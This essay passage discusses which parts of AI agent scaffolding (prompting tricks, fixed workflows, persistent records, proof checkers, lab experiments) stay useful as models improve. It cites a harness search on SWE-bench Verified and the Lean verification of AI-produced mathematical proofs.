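Prompting tricks are the most likely to disappear. They usually correct a habit, such as stopping early or giving too little effort, and developers can train a habit away. Anthropic's context resets disappeared after one change of model. But new models bring new habits. Sutherland was commenting on a prompt for a model strong enough to solve a hard open problem, and its engineers still thought they had to coax it to try.

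Fixed workflows also age badly, although some last longer than others. Codex's advantage shrank by more than half with the larger model. In the second Fermat project, a newer model worked with a general-purpose database instead of the specialized platform from the first. HarnessFlow's search offers another clue, because it was free to add any kind of structure. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, it arrived at its best harness through four rewrites:

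- a way to search the history of the code
- a fix for compatibility with the programming language's interpreter
- a way to look up particular functions and variables
- a way to shrink changes that were too large to submit.

These changes give the model better access to information or remove obstacles, and none of them tells it how to reason. Together they raised the score from 67.6% to 79.2% on the tasks the search used. The score on the test tasks rose less, from 67.1% to 75.4%, probably in part because the search had picked the winner by its validation score. These results come from a single benchmark and a small model, but a larger model would also need a way to read the code's history.

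Stronger models seem to still need records for a similar reason. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Work near the upper end would not fit in a million-token window, so even a "single agent" would need a way to keep its findings from one window to the next. The form of the record can change a great deal as models improve. A model that can organize its own notes may need only a place to store them, while an older one needed a template and repeated reminders.

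The need for evaluators may even grow. All four results in the table of mathematical advances have a Lean proof, and a Lean proof matters more when people can't follow the argument. A day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that nearly all of its proofs had apparently not yet been understood by anyone. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that its proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Without a proof checker, she and her colleagues might have needed months to find out whether it was right.

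The Riemann proof depended even more on a checker. It appeared as 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper, too much for mathematicians to read in a day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several different checkers.

Only 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the statements in the release, so people still had to check it.

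Experiments are the hardest part of the structure to replace with a better model. A stronger model might have picked better drugs than Robin did, but scientists would still have had to test them on cells. If models improve faster than laboratories, experiments will take up a larger share of the time needed to make a discovery.
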